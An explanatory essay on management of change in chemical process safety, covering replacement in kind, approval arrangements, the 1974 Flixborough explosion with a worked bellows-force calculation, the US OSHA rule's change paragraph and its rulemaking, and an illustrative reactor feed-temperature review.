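# Management of change in chemical process safety, and its use as a model for AI developers

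## What is management of change, and what counts as a change?

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing, authorising and recording a change to a hazardous process before anyone makes it. Oil refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms use it for modifications of every size, from a new reactor to a different grade of bolt. Mundy writes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that few people in the industry appreciated the idea in 1974, when a modified plant at Flixborough in England exploded. Today MOC is one part of process safety management (PSM), the set of management duties meant to prevent major fires, explosions and toxic releases. PSM also includes training, equipment maintenance, accident investigation and emergency planning.

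*Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives the purpose of management of change (MOC) as making sure that changes do not "inadvertently introduce new hazards or unknowingly increase risk of existing hazards". As the words "inadvertently" and "unknowingly" imply, MOC should prevent a firm from adding risk without noticing, but a firm may follow the procedure faithfully and still approve a change that adds some risk.

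### Why a modification can make a safe plant dangerous

A plant's designers use calculations to choose the thickness of a vessel wall, the metal of a pipe and the size of a relief valve. These calculations rest on assumptions about what will flow through the equipment, how hot it will be and how fast it will move. A relief valve opens when pressure climbs too high and lets gas escape to a safe place, and its designer sizes it for the largest flow that the process could plausibly send it. If the firm fits a bigger pump ten years later to raise output, the valve may be too small, even though it looks the same and the new pump runs well. Nobody will find out during normal operation, because the valve stays shut until there is an emergency.

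A change may not look like engineering. ABS Group's *Change Identification Issue*, a page in a risk consultancy's handbook on the causes of accidents, describes a purchasing department that switched suppliers to save money. The new supplier sold the same material at twice the concentration, so the components mixed badly and a batch was ruined. The firm's procedure did not flag a change because the material's name was the same. In another of ABS Group's examples, workers rerouted an air line around a water pipe that was missing from the designer's drawings. The detour left a low point where contaminants collected. ABS Group names no plants or dates, so these cases illustrate how people can miss a change but don't establish how often this happens.

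Reviewers can catch such things only if they know what the designers assumed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) therefore expects a plant to keep that knowledge in writing. The information required by its federal rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, includes the materials of construction, the safety systems, and the design basis of the relief system, meaning the assumptions behind its design.

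The plant also needs a process hazard analysis (PHA), a structured team study of what could go wrong in a process and which safeguards exist. Engineers and operating staff might go through the process section by section and ask what would happen if a pump stopped or a valve stuck open. Their answers apply to the plant as it was at the time of the study. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* warns that a study based on a standard checklist suits a stable process but can miss the most recent changes, which then go unevaluated. Between one full study and the next, MOC requires the firm to examine each change as it arises.

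Safe operating limits are the documented upper and lower bounds for temperature, pressure, flow, level and composition. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* bases them on what the equipment can withstand and how the process behaves. Plants normally run within narrower ranges, which are usually set for product quality or efficiency, according to AIChE's *Operating Limits*. For example, a reactor might make good product between 150 and 160 °C and stay safe up to 190 °C. Operators can change the temperature without MOC review within the range their written procedures allow. If that range is 150 to 160 °C, then on a literal reading of OSHA's guidance, a run at 170 °C needs MOC review, even though the reactor would still be safe.

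### What counts as a change

OSHA's guidance counts every modification to equipment, procedures, raw materials and processing conditions as a change, except replacements in kind. This includes experiments, new catalysts, and revisions to computer programs and alarm settings. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre goes further in *Management of Change* (2017), a guide for inspectors of major hazard sites. It covers the addition and removal of equipment, construction work near the site, and changes that follow from new knowledge about a chemical's toxicity or behaviour.

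Some changes happen without anyone proposing them. For example, an operator may get around a fault by departing from the usual sequence of steps. In *Management of Change* (2001), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board urged firms to apply MOC to such deviations as well as to planned modifications. This is hard because operators have to recognise, as they deviate, that they are making a change.

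A permanent change is the simplest to handle. The firm reviews it once, makes it, and updates the drawings, operating procedures and training to match.

Temporary changes need the same review as permanent ones, plus an end date. The Joint Research Centre considers that they may be as hazardous as permanent changes, or more so. It recommends a precise time limit, fresh approval for any extension, and a check at the end that the plant has returned to its former state. After a set number of extensions, the firm should either restore the old arrangement or treat the new one as permanent. These limits matter because reviewers may have accepted the change only for the period they had in mind. AIChE's summary of its process safety guidelines mentions a bypass pipe put into service in summer, with its heating to be installed later. This is reasonable in warm weather, but if nobody tracks the unfinished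 work, the pipe will still be unheated at the first frost. Mundy suggests that managers track how many temporary changes are past their due date, which is an easy way to find out whether a plant enforces its own time limits.

An emergency change is one for which the ordinary procedure would take too long. Plants run through nights and weekends, when most of the engineers are at home, and a shortage or a fault may force a decision within the hour. Mundy describes firms that allow a shortened review in such cases and carry out the fuller assessment at the first opportunity. He adds that enough competent people must be on hand at all times to judge whether the change is permissible. Firms restrict the shortened review because anyone in a hurry will be tempted to use it. Mosaic's *Appendix A Definitions* (2024), from the fertiliser producer's internal programme, reserves it for cases where fast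 action is necessary to avoid injury, equipment damage, environmental harm or "severe economic impact". The last ground is much looser than the others, because almost any stoppage costs money and the people who judge whether the cost is severe are the ones who want to restart.

An organisational change is a permanent or temporary change in staffing, duties, ownership or budget that can affect process safety. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Change* (2024), guidance from a county health department in California, lists mergers, downsizing and new technology among the causes. Halving a night shift changes no equipment, but the emergency plan may depend on two people reaching the shutdown controls while a third raises the alarm. The Joint Research Centre says that firms often overlook staff reductions, including retirements and outsourcing. Mundy finds that the industry still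 does not review organisational changes consistently. He points out that people can resign at any time and that some of what they know is difficult to measure.

### Replacement in kind, and the case of the gasket

With a definition this broad, a large plant would have too much paperwork if every new bolt had to go through MOC. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guideline, predicts that an MOC system would soon break down without a way to screen out jobs that change nothing. MOC does this by exempting any replacement in kind, which OSHA's rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

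Replacing a gasket shows how the test works. A gasket is a ring of compressible material that sits between the ends of two pipes, and bolts squeeze it until the joint stops leaking. Suppose the written specification for a joint gives the gasket's material, thickness and pressure rating, and the torque for the bolts. When the gasket wears out, a fitter replaces it with one that matches every entry and tightens the bolts to the same torque. Every calculation that held for the old gasket also holds for the new one, so reviewers would find nothing new, and the fitter can do the work without a review.

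Now suppose that the fitter uses a gasket of a different, stiffer material. ABS Group describes this case on a line carrying sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. The stiffer gasket would have lasted longer in that service, but it did not seal properly at the old torque, and gas escaped. A reviewer would have asked how tight the bolts must be for this material, and whether the bolts and pipe ends could take the extra load. Nobody asked, because the firm's procedure defined replacement in kind as the use of "similar or better" materials, and the maintenance department considered the new gasket superior. It was more durable, but the seal depended on how the gasket behaved under a given load, which the word "better" did not specify.

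The second gasket needs review because its material departs from the specification, not simply because the material is different. AIChE's *Replacement-in-kind (RIK)* allows an alternative as well as an identical item, if the design specification expressly permits the alternative and it does not harm the use of the equipment. If the engineers had approved both materials for the joint in advance, each with its own torque, the fitter could have chosen either, because someone would already have done the review.

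The test is therefore only as good as the written specification. Nearly any four-inch gasket would meet a specification that reads "gasket, four-inch". With no specification, the fitter can only compare the new part with the old one, which may itself have been wrong. Manufacturers also frequently change gasket materials, pressure ratings and installation instructions, according to AXA XL, so a part ordered under the old catalogue number may no longer match the old part.

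AXA XL also points out that the exemption is meant to let a job go ahead without review, yet somebody has to review the job to know that it qualifies. The insurer suggests keeping a list of jobs that reviewers have already classed as in kind, so that staff can compare new jobs against it. AIChE (2022) adds that the classification may need a specialist even before MOC begins. A list saves work on routine jobs, but staff cannot use it to tell whether a supplier has altered a part, which is one of the qualifications that AXA XL itself attaches. Some of the insurer's paired examples show how small the difference between a replacement in kind and a change can be.

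| Subject | Replacement in kind | Change that needs review |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | An identical valve | A valve without a rising stem in place of one that had it, where the procedure tells operators to open it a set number of turns |
| Equipment material | The same metal, size and pressure rating | Stainless steel in place of carbon steel |
| Running conditions | A higher temperature within specified limits | A cooling time below the specified limit |
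| Maintenance contractor | Another qualified contractor | A contractor chosen solely for a lower price |
| Operators on a shift | None | Any increase or reduction in their number |

Stainless steel resists rust better than carbon steel, but chlorides can crack it. As with the gasket, someone still needs to check what the apparent upgrade will touch.

The in-kind test works less well for people. AXA XL treats the promotion of a properly qualified operator to chief operator as a replacement in kind, whereas the Joint Research Centre lists changes of key personnel among the organisational changes that a site should identify. Both positions are defensible. A job description may list the qualifications for a post but omit the last holder's twenty years of experience with a difficult compressor. A written specification can cover almost everything that matters about a pipe but rarely does so for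 a person, which is a good reason to review more staffing changes than the in-kind test alone would catch.

### Who approves the change

Firms follow fairly standard steps. Someone requests a change, and qualified reviewers look for new hazards. AIChE expects these reviewers to be independent of the requester in most cases. Management then approves the request, demands amendments or refuses it. The depth of the review depends on the change. OSHA's guidance accepts a checklist and one authorised person for a minor, well-understood change, and suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments for a complex one. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, from the British safety regulator HSE, similarly recommends that several departments authorise the operating procedures for use during a change. Before the modified process starts, the firm carries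 out a pre-startup safety review to check that workers built and documented the change as approved and that everyone affected has been trained.

Practice differs on who gives final approval. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines*, a checklist drawn from an AIChE handbook, allows either the reviewers or a separate approver to give it. In both cases, the reviewers and the approver normally work for the firm that wants the change. Lawmakers have to decide whether approval within the firm is enough, and they can assign the power to approve changes in three ways.

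They can let the firm decide alone. The people who know the plant best then decide quickly, and if they misjudge the decision, the firm finds out through its own audits or an accident.

Governments can let the firm decide whether to make a change and have a regulator inspect later. The Joint Research Centre wrote its guide for these inspections. An inspector checks that a procedure exists and covers temporary changes, that responsibilities are assigned, and that the documents are up to date. An inspection can expose a careless system and push the firm to fix it, but by then the plant may have been running with a bad change for months.

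Or they can require the regulator to accept the change first. An outsider with no stake in production can then stop a mistake before it reaches the plant, but the review causes delay and the regulator needs enough expert staff to understand what the firm proposes.

The US federal rule and California's refinery rule let the firm decide on a change and the regulator inspect later. UK offshore law requires the regulator to accept a material change first. A material change is a revision likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the installation's safety case, the document in which the operator shows that it has identified and controlled the major accident risks. The operator decides on lesser changes itself. Some such threshold is unavoidable, because a regulator who had to accept every change would soon be overwhelmed by the same paperwork that the in-kind exemption spares the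 firm. Somebody then has to judge which side of the threshold each change falls on.

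## What happened at Flixborough, and what did it teach about modifying a plant?

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Flixborough works, a chemical plant about three miles from Scunthorpe, England, and killed 28 people. The plant made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon, and belonged to Nypro (UK) Limited, which Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board jointly owned. The government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which blamed a pipe that Nypro's staff had designed, built and put into service in less than four days, two months before the explosion (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975).

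The pipe belonged to a section of the plant, completed in 1972, where air reacted with cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol. The cyclohexane flowed by gravity through six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the last, at 155 °C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², or about eight and a half atmospheres. In the open air cyclohexane boils at about 80 °C, so a large leak would turn into a cloud of flammable vapour almost at once. Short horizontal pipes, 28 inches across, joined each reactor to the next. Each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated section of thin steel that lets hot equipment expand without straining the joints.

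### The crack, the pipe and the restart

The trouble began with an earlier change that nobody treated as a change, probably because it looked like a precaution. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the outside of reactor 5 to deal with small leaks of cyclohexane. The water contained nitrates, which can crack steel under stress, and Nypro's managers did not know this. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, suggests that a review might not have caught the danger, because that might have taken both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how the steel could corrode.

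On the evening of 27 March 1974, cyclohexane began to leak through a crack in reactor 5, and managers shut the plant down. By morning they knew the crack was about six feet long. Six managers and engineers met and decided to remove reactor 5, connect reactor 4 directly to reactor 6, and restart with the remaining five. They did not wait to learn what had caused the crack, and they did not open the other reactors to look for more cracks. Only the area engineer, Blackman, was seriously worried about this. The group treated the connection as "a routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

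The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Workers welded three lengths of it into a dog-leg, a pipe with two bends, to cover the drop in height. They bolted this between the two old 28-inch connecting pipes, which still had their bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The Court found that staff had made two calculations, although Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, writes that nobody made any. They had checked that the pipe was wide enough for the flow, and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure. A straight pipe would have held, but the second calculation didn't account for the bends or for the bellows at each end.

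Blackman sketched a support that would have fixed the ends of the pipe to the reactors' base. Nobody built it, and he did not insist on it. Workers left the pipe resting on four scaffold poles they had put there to carry its weight during assembly. The poles could not stop it from rising or moving sideways. One witness later noticed that the pipe seemed to lift slightly off the poles when it was under pressure.

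Before the restart, staff filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks. That was barely above the working pressure and well below the 11 kg/cm² at which the safety valves would open. The relevant British Standard called for a test with water at 1.3 times the design pressure, which was above 11 kg/cm². The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster. Water hardly compresses, so a pipe that fails in a water test releases little energy. The section was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

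### What one calculation would have shown

A bellows stretches easily, so it cannot hold a pipe in place against the pressure inside. The fluid pushes on each end of the pipe as it would on a piston, with a force equal to the pressure times the area. In a straight pipe, these two forces point directly towards each other and only squeeze the pipe along its length. In the dog-leg, the upper force acted 14 inches above the lower one, so together they tended to turn the pipe, and the bellows had to resist this turning.

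A circle 28 inches across has an area of about 3,970 square centimetres, so a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² exerts a force of about 35 tonnes on each end. The Court's figure is higher, at 38 tonnes, because 28 inches is the narrowest width of the bellows and the pressure also acts inside the folds. The Court's figure corresponds to an effective diameter of just over 29 inches.

To find the sideways force, an engineer would balance two turning effects. The sideways force at each bellows, multiplied by the distance between the bellows, must equal the end force multiplied by the difference in height. The difference in height was 14 inches, or 0.36 metres. The Court's figures imply that the centres of the bellows were about 4.8 metres apart, a distance that anyone on the site could have measured with a tape. So the sideways force was:

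35 tonnes × 0.36 m ÷ 4.8 m ≈ 2.6 tonnes

The Court gives about 2.8 tonnes, and the difference comes from its larger end force. Its formula is F = PAe/L, where PA is the end force, e is half the difference in height and L is half the distance between the bellows. The 4.8 metres was calculated backwards from the Court's results, so only the end force is an independent check.

Each bellows therefore had to resist a sideways load of roughly the weight of two family cars, although bellows are not meant to carry any sideways load. An engineer who had calculated the load would not have needed to know how strong the bellows were, because any substantial sideways load meant that the pipe had to be anchored. Even without the calculation, anyone could have learned this from the bellows manufacturer's guide, which explained, with diagrams, that two bellows must not be out of line in the same pipe unless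 the pipe has adequate support.

The sum would not have predicted when the pipe would fail. The Court concluded that nobody in 1974 knew enough to estimate that reliably, and investigators spent months experimenting to find out. They built a replica at the site, between two of the surviving reactors. At 160 °C and 9.8 kg/cm², both bellows suddenly bulged out of shape, which engineers call squirm, but they did not leak. They burst only at 14.6 kg/cm², far above any pressure the plant was likely to have reached.

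This result seemed to count against the pipe as the cause. David Newland, a professor at the University of Sheffield, explained why the original might have behaved differently. The replica's bellows were softer than average. Stiffer bellows would withstand a higher pressure and then give way with more energy, so the moving pipe could fold at its lower bend and tear off both bellows. Newland calculated that, at 150 °C, the probability of this was low at 9.3 kg/cm² and high at 10.6 kg/cm². Both pressures were below the setting of the safety valves, so the valves could not have protected the pipe.

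### The last start-up

The pipe held for two months. At the end of May staff shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere, and on 1 June they were heating it up again. At least one technician habitually let the pressure climb to about 9.2 kg/cm² during start-up before releasing the excess. The pressure reached roughly that level in the morning, when the reactors were still well below their working temperature. The Court thought it quite possible that the afternoon shift reached the same pressure with hotter reactors, which would have tested the bellows more severely than ever before. Nobody can confirm this, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the records.

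The Court refused to blame the operators. Their practice was harmless on the plant as originally designed, because the safety valves would have opened before the pressure became dangerous. The new pipe had lowered the pressure the plant could withstand. A review of the change should have produced new safe operating limits, but Nypro's staff kept working to the old ones.

When the pipe folded, cyclohexane poured out of two 28-inch holes. About half a minute later, at 4.53 pm, the cloud exploded with a force that the Court estimated at 15 to 45 tons of TNT. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room. The explosion injured another 36 people on the site and damaged 1,821 houses. It also destroyed the main office block, which was empty because it was a Saturday.

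### The rival explanations

Nypro's consultants and two experts hired by its insurers proposed that a different pipe, an 8-inch one behind the reactors, had failed first. Investigators had found a 50-inch split in this pipe and two loose bolts on a nearby valve. On this theory, cyclohexane leaked past the loose bolts and caught fire, the flame weakened the 8-inch pipe until it burst, and a small explosion then knocked down the dog-leg.

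The Court accepted that the bolts had probably been loose beforehand, but it found most of the later steps improbable. The flame would have had to heat steel to about 900 °C without setting off a nearby sprinkler sensor designed to respond at 68 °C. The aluminium box that directed the flame would also have had to stay intact, although aluminium melts at about 650 °C. The Court compared the theory to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. Its own explanation required only one unlikely event. The Court admitted that it would readily have abandoned this explanation for a more probable one, so its verdict rests partly on the weakness of the alternative.

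Some engineers have since favoured another explanation, in which water boiled inside a reactor. Water is heavier than cyclohexane and can collect beneath it at the bottom of a reactor during start-up. If the water became hot enough, it could boil violently and send a surge of pressure into the dog-leg. The Court considered the general possibility of a sudden rise in pressure and rejected every internal cause suggested to it. No records survive from the final shift, so the question is hard to settle beyond doubt.

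These theories would change the account of what triggered the failure. A severe enough surge or small explosion might have broken even a well-made pipe, in which case a proper design review might not have saved the plant. But the dog-leg would still have been unacceptable, because nobody had shown that it was strong enough for normal operation. No party at the inquiry disputed that its rupture released the cyclohexane for the main explosion, and Nypro admitted early on that it was responsible for the faults in the design.

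### Who could have judged the design

Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer named Riggall, had left early in 1974. While the company looked for a successor, Boynton, the services engineer, coordinated the department. He had trained in electrical engineering, and the Court said the company should not have given him the job even temporarily. The general works manager and the managing director were chemical engineers. Blackman and his staff had practical experience, but none was a professionally qualified mechanical engineer. According to the Department of Employment report, nobody on the site had the qualifications and authority to deal with a novel engineering problem and insist on a solution.

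Nypro knew of this weakness. It had told its engineers they could consult J. F. Hughes, an experienced engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board. Nobody called him about the crack or the pipe. Hughes told the Court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before a restart. The inspections would have kept the plant shut for several days, and the Court believed, without being certain, that someone would then have recognised at least some of the problems with the pipe.

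The Court could not establish who had first suggested the bypass, and it found that nobody had overall control of the design, construction or testing, or checked the work afterwards. Jenson, Lawford, Norman and colleagues (2019), in *Safety under scrutiny*, write that the acting chief mechanical engineer signed off the modification. That suggests an approval step went wrong, but the Court describes a less formal process.

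The Court found no evidence that Nypro had placed production before safety, and it cleared everyone of knowingly taking a risk to restart the plant. But it had no doubt that the desire to restart led them to overlook the hazards. Turney finds these passages hard to reconcile. They are compatible if the managers sincerely believed that the pipe was simple. In that case, asking them to put safety first would have achieved little, because they saw no danger.

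### What Britain changed

The Court's main recommendation was that firms should design, build, test and maintain any modification "to the same standards as the original plant". By that standard, the dog-leg would have needed design calculations, a proper drawing, anchored supports and a water test.

It also recommended that a person "recognised by the appropriate authority as competent" should inspect and test any pressure system containing hazardous materials after a significant modification, before it went back into use. This falls between approval by the firm and approval by a regulator, because the authority would decide who was fit to inspect but would not have to judge each modification. The inspection would come only after the firm had chosen and built the change, but it would still have caught the dog-leg before the restart.

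These proposals deal with how well engineers carry out a modification. They would have done little about the cooling water, which involved no new equipment to design or test. An article in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers launched in the months after Flixborough, went further. According to Turney, it recommended that every works set up a system for checking spending proposals, however small, for unforeseen effects on relief systems and other protection. It also called for a thorough hazard study of minor modifications and of changes in operating procedures, process conditions and materials. Turney considers these recommendations extremely close to the procedures firms use today.

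The method it recommended was the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a form of process hazard analysis in which the team considers departures from the intended flow, pressure or temperature. The chemical company ICI was using HAZOP on new plants before 1974. Jenson and colleagues report that after Flixborough, managers at other companies began to ask how vulnerable they were, and such methods became much more common. They give no figures on how quickly formal control of modifications spread.

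The government moved more slowly than the engineers. When it appointed the Court in June 1974, it also announced an expert committee on large hazardous plants, which became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. The Court left the committee the wider questions of where to build such plants and how to lay them out. These included the position of control rooms, which mattered greatly at Flixborough and had nothing to do with the modification. In April 1975 the employment secretary, Michael Foot, told Parliament that he had sent the Court's report to the chairman of the Health and Safety Commission for immediate consideration (Hansard, 1975).

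Turney says the committee's work led to regulations on the notification of sites that handle hazardous substances, a forerunner of the European and British major accident rules now in force. Jenson and colleagues also trace the 1989 regulations on pressure systems to Flixborough. Those regulations laid down what to do after a modification. HSE later used the accident to illustrate its onshore guidance. Its *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* lists the missing assessment, drawing and pressure test, and links the case to HSE's advice on plant modification.

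When the US federal rule made MOC a legal duty in 1992, British engineers had been recommending something very similar for 17 years. A stricter offshore regime came only in response to the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988.

### Would a modern procedure have stopped the bypass?

The Court thought such a combination of errors was very unlikely to happen again. Turney, writing in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* forty years after the accident, is less confident. He judges that a formal change system, together with sound design principles, "would almost certainly have prevented the disaster", but he also asks whether today's systems would cope with the unplanned changes that led to it.

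There is a strong case that the procedure would have caught the problems with the pipe. A 20-inch dog-leg in place of a reactor could not have passed as a replacement in kind, so it would have gone to review. The reviewers would have needed a drawing, which would have shown the difference in height that the meeting missed. Mundy adds that a reviewer might have noticed the lack of supports, and that a good system would then have tracked the missing support until someone installed it. The plant would have had to build what Blackman sketched before restarting.

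A formal review of the pipe might not have helped, because the works engineer's post was empty. Turney points out that Nypro did not plan the engineer's departure, and that even now a resignation would not necessarily trigger a review. Without one, the people available to review the pipe would have been much the same people who attended the meeting on 28 March. If Boynton had signed as acting head of engineering, the form would have been complete but the pipe would have been the same. Managers who were losing production might also have used the shortened review that some firms allow in an emergency.

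Turney advises firms to expect to lose people through resignation, accident or illness, and to arrange for someone else to supply their expertise. A large company may find it in another division, while a small one may need consultants. Nypro had made such an arrangement with Hughes, but it failed because it relied on the engineers to recognise when they needed help, and nobody realised that the pipe posed a problem. A rule requiring a qualified mechanical engineer to sign off any such change would have forced them to call him, whether or not they saw the need. Mundy describes computerised systems that enforce this by accepting signatures only from people with the right competence. The firm must still decide who is competent, and in the spring of 1974 Nypro had put Boynton in charge of coordinating its engineers.

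## What must a US plant do before it makes a change?

The US federal requirements for MOC take up fewer than 200 words, in paragraph (l) of the process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. OSHA enforces the rule, which took effect in May 1992. An employer must write a procedure for managing changes, consider five matters before each change, train the people affected by the change before start-up, and update the plant's documents. The employer chooses who authorises the change. It does not have to send the change to OSHA for approval or show that the remaining risk is below any set level.

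### Which plants and which changes

The rule applies to a process that holds at least the threshold quantity of a chemical on OSHA's list, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or highly flammable liquid in one place. Connected vessels count as one process, and so do separate vessels close enough to be involved in the same release. Retail premises, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites without regular staff are exempt. So are flammable liquids stored in unpressurised tanks, if they stay below their boiling point without chilling. A depot that only stores petrol this way may therefore be able to modify its tanks without having to follow paragraph (l).

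An employer with a covered process must manage changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and any change to facilities that affects the process. The only exemption is a replacement in kind. Small, temporary and urgent changes all need review. Some firms shorten the review in an emergency, but the rule's wording still requires them to consider the same five matters before they act.

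### The five matters

Before any change, the employer's procedure must address:

1. the technical basis for the change, meaning the engineering reasons for expecting it to work;
2. its impact on safety and health;
3. modifications to operating procedures;
4. the time period for the change, which matters most if it is temporary;
5. the authorisation it requires.

The employer must then inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance staff and contractors, before the affected part of the process starts up. If the change makes the written safety information or operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them. Paragraph (l) sets no deadline for these updates, but the employer must certify every year that the operating procedures are current.

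The rule is much more specific about a process hazard analysis (PHA) than about the review of a change. For a PHA, the employer must use one of six named methods or an equivalent. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations, and must include someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the method. Paragraph (l), which covers changes, doesn't require a particular method or team. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management* suggests a hazard evaluation for complex changes, but it is not mandatory. The employer must update the PHA at least every five years, so a qualified team may not examine a change until years after the plant has started using it.

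The rule requires authorisation for a change, but the employer may let the person who proposed the change give it. AIChE advises against this in most cases. Employees have a right to see the safety information, and the employer must consult them when it develops its MOC system, but they cannot veto a change.

Paragraph (l) also sets no limit on how much a change may affect safety. An employer could record that a change makes a fire slightly more likely, explain why the change is still worthwhile, and authorise it without breaching the paragraph. Other parts of the rule set some limits. For example, the employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" and must control the hazards that a process hazard analysis identifies. These duties can rule out a plainly bad design, but they do not give reviewers a numerical limit for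 judging a change.

### Why OSHA left the decision to employers

OSHA began work on the rule after a series of chemical disasters. In 1984 a leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people, and the following year a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the final rule, explains that the agency's existing standards dealt mostly with routine exposure to chemicals and did little to prevent large accidental releases. After Institute, OSHA carried out special inspections of part of the chemical industry and concluded that inspectors needed to examine a plant's management as well as its physical condition.

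The report on those inspections also argued that detailed technical specifications "tend to freeze technology" and may discourage employers from doing more. It recommended performance-oriented standards instead, which set a goal and let the employer choose the means. This is a good argument for letting each firm design its own MOC procedure, since OSHA could not have listed in advance every safe modification for every kind of plant. It is a weaker argument for giving the firm the final decision on every change, because a regulator could leave the procedure to the firm and still review the few changes that matter most.

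Congress required the rule to include MOC. In November 1990, four months after OSHA published its proposal, the Clean Air Act Amendments ordered the agency to issue a process safety standard with at least 14 elements, including a written procedure to manage change. Congress did not require the government to approve the changes.

OSHA received more than 175 comments on the whole proposal and heard almost 4,000 pages of testimony. The MOC paragraph had wide support. OSHA considered it one of the most important parts of the rule because many of the incidents it had reviewed began with a change. It gave Flixborough as the example. People disagreed about which changes and workers the paragraph should cover, but nobody commented on the five matters.

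Johnson Wax complained that OSHA's proposed rule exempted replacements in kind without defining them. Exxon feared that people would take the term to mean a part of the same brand and model, so it proposed defining it as a replacement that meets the design specification. OSHA adopted Exxon's definition almost word for word. The definition is convenient for a plant that buys parts from several suppliers.

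Air Products wanted the paragraph to cover changes in operating procedures, arguing that they deserved the same scrutiny as physical changes. OSHA replied that it had always intended to cover them, and added the word "procedures", which was missing from Congress's list. The addition later became important for staff and budget cuts.

Amoco and the American Iron and Steel Institute asked OSHA to narrow the rule's wording on facilities. The institute pointed out that a steelworks building can be very large, and that many changes to it would not affect the process inside. OSHA agreed and limited the duty to changes that affect a covered process.

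Several commenters wanted to limit training to the people who operate the process. OSHA refused, because a maintenance worker or contractor who does not know about a change could cause an accident by doing the job in the usual way. The proposal called for training as early as practicable before the change, but OSHA relaxed this in the final rule, which allows training at any time before start-up.

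OSHA accepted some of the industry's requests and rejected others. For the neighbouring paragraph on equipment maintenance, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and others asked OSHA to let each employer decide which equipment was critical. OSHA kept its own list and added pumps to it, because it thought separate lists would cause confusion. But it agreed to replace "certification" with "document" for inspection records, because some companies thought "certification" might imply an assurance from an outside body. Under both paragraphs, OSHA decided what employers had to manage and left them to judge whether the result was safe.

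### Raising a reactor's feed temperature

Suppose a plant feeds liquid into a stirred reactor at 45 °C. The reaction gives off heat, and a cooling system keeps the reactor at 120 °C. In winter one ingredient crystallises in the feed line and blocks it, so the production manager wants to heat the feed to 65 °C. This seems like a small change that needs only a higher heater setting. The plant and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the federal rule and OSHA's guidance.

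| Step | Form or record | Who handles it | Question | What could stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Change request | Production manager and MOC coordinator | Is 65 °C outside the written operating range? | A smaller increase, within the range, would cure the blockages |
| Technical basis | Engineering note | Process engineer | Will 65 °C keep the ingredient dissolved? | No test data at that temperature |
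| Safety and health | Hazard review worksheet | Operations, maintenance and safety staff | What could go wrong at 65 °C that could not at 45 °C? | Too little cooling, or unsuitable equipment |
| Procedures and time period | Draft operating procedure with an end date | Shift supervisor and operators | What must operators do differently, and for how long? | No workable response to an emergency |
| Authorisation | Approval sheet | Heads of operations, maintenance and safety | Are the conditions for approval adequate? | A refusal or a demand for amendments |
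| Pre-startup safety review | Checklist and training records | Review team | Does the plant match what the managers approved? | Unfinished work or untrained staff |
| Close-out | Revised drawings, limits and procedures | MOC coordinator | Do the documents match the plant? | Any action still open |

The operating procedures allow a feed temperature of 40 to 50 °C. The documented safe upper limit is 55 °C, and an automatic trip stops the feed at that temperature. The request therefore needs MOC review, and the plant will have to revise the safe limit and the trip setting. The process engineer confirms from laboratory tests that the ingredient stays dissolved at 65 °C.

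The hazard review team then works out what the hotter feed will do to the cooling system. Cold feed helps to cool the reactor, because it absorbs heat as it warms up to 120 °C. The reaction releases 600 kilowatts (kW). Feed enters at 2.5 kilograms a second, and each kilogram absorbs 2 kilojoules for every degree it warms. If the team ignores heat lost through the walls, the cooling system must remove the rest:

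At 45 °C: 600 − 2.5 × 2 × (120 − 45) = 225 kW

At 65 °C: 600 − 2.5 × 2 × (120 − 65) = 325 kW

Heating the feed by 20 degrees adds 44% to the load on the cooling system. In winter the system can remove 400 kW, which is enough, so a trial in January would not have revealed a problem. In summer, when the cooling water is warmer, the system can remove only 250 kW. The reactor would then settle at about 135 °C, which is above its safe limit of 130 °C, the temperature above which the contents start to decompose.

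The team also asks what would happen if the cooling failed. The reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid. If feed kept flowing and the reaction released heat at the same rate, the liquid would reach 130 °C in about 17 minutes with the current feed and about 11 minutes with the hotter feed. The emergency procedure gives operators 15 minutes to restart the cooling pump before they must stop the feed. That would be too late with the hotter feed, so the team shortens the limit to five minutes. The maintenance engineer also finds that a flexible hose in the feed line is rated only to 60 °C, and orders one rated for a higher temperature.

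The team recommends the change for winter only (1 November to 31 March), with the new hose, the new emergency procedure and a trip setting of 70 °C. The three department heads sign. This plant's procedure lets any one of them block the change. Another plant could let its manager decide alone and still comply with the federal rule.

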